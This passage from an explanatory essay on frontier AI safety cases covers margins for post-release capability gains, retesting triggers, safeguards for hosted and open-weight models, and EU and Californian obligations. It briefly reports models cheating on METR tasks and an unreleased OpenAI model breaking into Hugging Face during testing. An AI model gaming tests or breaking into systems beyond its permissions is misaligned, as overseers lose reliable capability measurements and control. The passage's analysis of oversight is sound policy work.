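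This allowance is for OpenAI's next models, not for later gains from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. It covers those gains only if users cannot make the released model more capable than the worst-case successor. That is plausible but not certain, since a larger token budget alone raised the best models' time horizon about sevenfold on AISI's hacking tasks.

METR had checked this possibility for its own tasks, and none of the changes it tried made close to a fivefold difference. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had ever used, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. The Codex scaffold did worse than METR's own. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

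The forecast holds only if the trend continues, and METR could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including one that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. That assurance partly answers the defeater about undisclosed improvements, since the developer is the party most likely to have some, but it does not cover improvements that attackers keep secret.

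### Whether anyone can check a margin

Nobody has shown that any of these margins is large enough. Anthropic chose a factor of six because that factor was larger than the interval between tests, not because it had measured later gains. A precise number can also give false confidence, because a board that hears of a "sixfold buffer" may not realise that the company cannot tell whether its tests provide one.

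The best defense of an explicit margin is that outsiders can at least check it. In the example with AISI's curve, the developer allows 18 points for a tenfold increase in budget, and anyone with access to the model can test that prediction. At the prices AISI paid, each run with 500 million tokens might cost around $100. The margin was generous if the score is 35% and too small if it is 55%. If the developer had claimed only that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold, no result could contradict the claim. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons.

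The reliability of a check depends on the measurement it uses. METR's forecast has a figure and a date, so it is unusually easy to test in principle. But in July 2026, three months after the forecast period ended, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 20 hours depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

A margin that was large enough for one model may also be too small for the next, especially as newer models gain more from large budgets. A company could still learn how large a margin each of its old models had needed by rerunning its original tests on them every year with the best current scaffolds, budgets and training methods. It could then base the next model's margin on the largest of those gains, and publish the figures so that others could see when such margins became too small.

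## What happens when a released model proves more capable than assessed

Suppose the developer in the hacking example releases its model after it scores 22% against a threshold of 40%. Four months later, a programmer publishes a scaffold that raises a similar model's score from 22% to 33%. The developer has to notice this, find out whether the scaffold works as well on its own model, identify which safety claims relied on the old score, and decide whether people can keep using the model as before.

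Goemans and colleagues include a branch for this work in their safety case template. They designed it for new kinds of cyberattack, which a developer cannot test for in advance, but capabilities gained after release call for the same preparations. The developer has to show that it monitors both the model's use and the wider threat landscape. It also needs a written procedure for updating the safety case when circumstances change (a revision protocol) and another for taking the model offline quickly if the case is failing (an emergency protocol).

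### Signals and triggers

Public leaderboards are the easiest signal to follow, but a record score helps only if the entry lists the exact model version, scaffold and inference budget. Without those details, the developer cannot tell whether its old model improved or somebody used a newer one. Reports of misuse show what people with a real motive achieved, but they are harder to interpret, because a criminal may only have used a jailbreak to reach an ability the developer already knew about.

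Outside researchers can tell a jailbreak from a real gain if they have the right access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to giving an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning where it exists. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who had a week with a model before release could therefore keep testing it for as long as it is on sale. However, the code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, and it exempts models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one already shown to be safe.

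A signal leads to a retest only if something obliges the developer to run one. The simplest trigger is a fixed date, which can catch gains that nobody has noticed, but only at the next scheduled test. Developers can also retest whenever they change the model or its tools, as OpenAI did with its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, rating the new version High for both cybersecurity and biology. This trigger is dependable because a developer always knows about its own changes, but it doesn't cover gains that outsiders make with a model the developer hasn't changed.

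New evidence about elicitation covers that case, but someone has to judge how much evidence is enough. A developer could limit this discretion by setting a threshold in advance, such as promising to retest whenever a published method raises a comparable model's score by more than half of the remaining margin. With a margin of 18 points, the 11-point gain from the new scaffold would require a retest.

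The retest should start by repeating the original test, to confirm that any difference comes from the new scaffold. If the model has web search, the evaluators need to block pages with solutions published since the release, or write new exercises. They also need the copy of the model without safeguards from the first assessment, which the developer should have kept.

### Tracing a change through the safety case

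Engineers in other industries have long had to revise safety cases for equipment already in use. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, describes a five-step process. Engineers recognise that something has cast doubt on the case, identify the part of the argument it affects, trace the claims that depend on that part, choose a repair, and rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim down.

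Their main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and has to respond within five seconds. The safety case supports the five-second claim with tests and a separate analysis of the program, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the software that did the analysis. This casts doubt on the 2.7-second figure and potentially on the five-second claim. The tests still support that claim by a comfortable margin, so the operator could carry on with a weaker argument. Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is probably to correct the analysis software and run it again.

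Doubt about a piece of evidence extends to every claim that rests on it. In the hacking example, a better scaffold casts doubt on the score of 22%, then on the claim that the model cannot raise a novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and finally on the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If an assumption is in doubt, so is everything the developer argued from it. A developer that assumed attackers would have no better scaffold than its own should also recheck its tests in biology and AI research.

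A capability gain in one model can also undermine another model's safety case. Fable 5's safeguards relied partly on the inability of Claude Opus 4.8, so a large gain in Opus 4.8's capabilities would force Anthropic to revise the case for Fable 5. Kelly and McDermid warn that their method follows only the dependencies recorded in the safety case, so it would find this one only if Anthropic had recorded it.

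Some assumptions stop being true without any noticeable event. Kelly and McDermid give the example of train drivers who hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it automatically, although the safety case assumes that they will react. Falling token prices could undermine an inability claim in a similar way. A developer may have assumed that no criminal group could afford 500 million tokens per attempt, and no published paper will alert the developer when that stops being true.

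A margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone, can stop the damage from spreading. If the hacking model scores 33% on the retest, it is still below 40%, and the claims that depend on its staying below that can stand. But the margin has shrunk from 18 points to 7. At the rate in AISI's example, 5.4 points per doubling of tokens, an attacker could use up the rest with about two and a half times as many tokens. Independent kinds of evidence can also stop the damage from spreading, provided that they don't share a weakness. An automated test and a trial with human novices could both be wrong if the same evaluators overlooked the same technique.

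Kelly and McDermid also suggest that engineers record their reasons whenever they decide that a change has no effect. AI developers could easily do the same. Without a record, an auditor cannot tell whether a company examined a new scaffold and had good reason to dismiss it, or never noticed it.

Keeping such a case up to date by hand is laborious, and Kelly and McDermid found software vital for all but trivially simple arguments. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed a partly automated system for AI, based on methods from self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators to its claims, and the system flags a claim for review when an indicator passes its limit. One indicator could be the best public score of any comparable model. The system would make damaged claims quicker to find, but someone still has to choose good indicators, and a scaffold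 that criminals keep secret would not affect any of them.

### Responses for hosted and open-weight models

A developer that can no longer defend its original claim has several ways to respond, but most of them require control over the model.

| Response | Model on the developer's machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters and refusals | Apply to every user at once | Users can keep the old version or remove the new safeguards |
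| Restricted access | The developer can vet users, cap token budgets and close its fine-tuning service | Affects only the developer's own service |
| Withdrawal | Ends ordinary access | Ends downloads from the developer, but copies remain |
| Warnings and help for potential victims | Useful while other measures take effect | Often the main response left |

Stronger safeguards can make a capable model acceptable, but the developer then has to replace its inability argument with evidence that attackers cannot get past those safeguards. Restricting access may let the developer keep a narrower inability claim, such as that the model stays below 40% within a capped token budget. Attackers could get around a cap on each account by splitting the work between several accounts, so the developer would also need to detect that. Even withdrawing the model would not remove the answers users already have,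 or any models they may have trained on those answers.

AI Lab Watch argues that the danger from misuse of hosted models is relatively low, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens, and the developer can then take the model down. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers make many attempts and victims complain, than for a biological weapon, where the first visible misuse could be a disaster.

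For open-weight models, the most useful precaution comes before publication. The EU code gives the example of keeping the parameters private at first. A developer could run the model as a service for six months, see what users get it to do, and publish the weights only if the inability claim still holds. This trial would reveal little about fine-tuning unless the developer also let users or researchers fine-tune the model during that time.

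### Slow detection and commercial pressure

Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters for their monitoring branch. Harm could occur before the developer can detect it through monitoring and respond, particularly when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. Goemans and colleagues' template leaves both problems for a full safety case to resolve.

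A developer could easily take two weeks to notice a new scaffold, four to retest the model and one to decide what to do, which would give an attacker seven weeks to use the scaffold. An emergency protocol can shorten that period by requiring precautions, such as a temporary limit on very long runs, while the tests are still under way.

OpenAI now has a rule of this kind for its own research. After one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Because the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, it would not detect that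 a better scaffold had made a model more capable. But a protocol for released models could also make a pause the default.

The break-in also shows how underestimating a model can make the mistake harder to notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that bases its monitoring on a model's capability rating will monitor the models it has underrated less closely than it should.

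Withdrawing a released model can be disruptive, because customers will have built products on it. A company could reduce the disruption by keeping an older, less capable model available as a replacement. It could also decide in advance what result would lead to withdrawal, or give the decision to someone outside the product team.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise.

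### What the EU code requires

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that signs takes on detailed duties that apply after it releases a model. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, according to MLex (2025). ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused, arguing that the code goes far beyond the AI Act, the law behind it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

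Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. This is much the same information that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

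After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The European Commission's code gives several examples:

- one of the conditions in the report has come true
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through more training, new tools or a larger inference budget
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
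- evaluation methods have improved materially, or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

The last of these covers a newly published scaffold, even if the company has changed nothing. The company must then repeat its full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that still apply. If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

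The deadlines are looser. If the company itself changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it should finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The company then has five business days after approving the updated report to give it to the AI Office. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

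Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, and it might argue that an outsider's scaffold does not change them. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. The old model may then no longer be among its most capable, so the six-month rule would stop applying to it while users continued to find better ways of running it. The company would still have a general duty to respond to new evidence, but that duty depends on the company noticing the evidence and judging it material.

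The AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and require corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August.

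According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025. Enforcement will therefore start last for the models that users have had the most time to improve.

Access to documents may not reveal how a company made its decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, notes that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions in their own right. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating what developers choose. A company's decision that a new scaffold was not material enough to require an update would be a good candidate for inclusion.

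### Incident reports and company promises

The EU code has separate duties for serious incidents. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. These deadlines are much firmer than the one for reassessing a model, but they apply only after an incident has happened.

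California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less when outsiders improve the performance of an unchanged model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights. The law does not require developers to report that a model scored higher with someone else's scaffold, because that is not a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

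However, SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise to retest released models can therefore become a legal duty, so its exact wording matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and EU rules, states that the company documents the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification may fail. But it says only that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, which does not commit OpenAI to retesting a released model.

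OpenAI's main risk framework also focuses on the release decision. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If OpenAI discovered that a released model had reached High, the same principle would require it to add safeguards quickly or take the model down. Anthropic's framework makes a review of released models more likely, because its regular Risk Reports must cover every model it has publicly deployed.

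### Real re-ratings are rare

There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer publicly raising the risk rating of an unchanged model after release. The closest example is a rating that OpenAI lowered. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, published with the model of that name in August 2025, rated the model's reasoning version High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

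Lowering a rating can be reasonable when the original was precautionary and later evidence is reassuring. But The Decoder also reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after release, and that some users got step-by-step guides that staff said high-school biology students could follow. Those answers may show only that the safeguards were weak, not that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not report the incidents to the authorities, and no law required it to.

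Developers have recently raised their capability assessments and restricted models mostly before general release, as with OpenAI's finding about Astra. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group at first because of safety concerns. Neither company had to withdraw its model from the general public.

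The lack of upward re-ratings might mean that post-release gains have seldom been large enough to cross a threshold. Precautionary ratings also make upward re-ratings less likely, because a model already rated High cannot rise to High later. But developers replace their models every few months and have little commercial reason to run expensive tests on the old ones, so a model could have crossed a threshold a year after its release without anyone retesting it.
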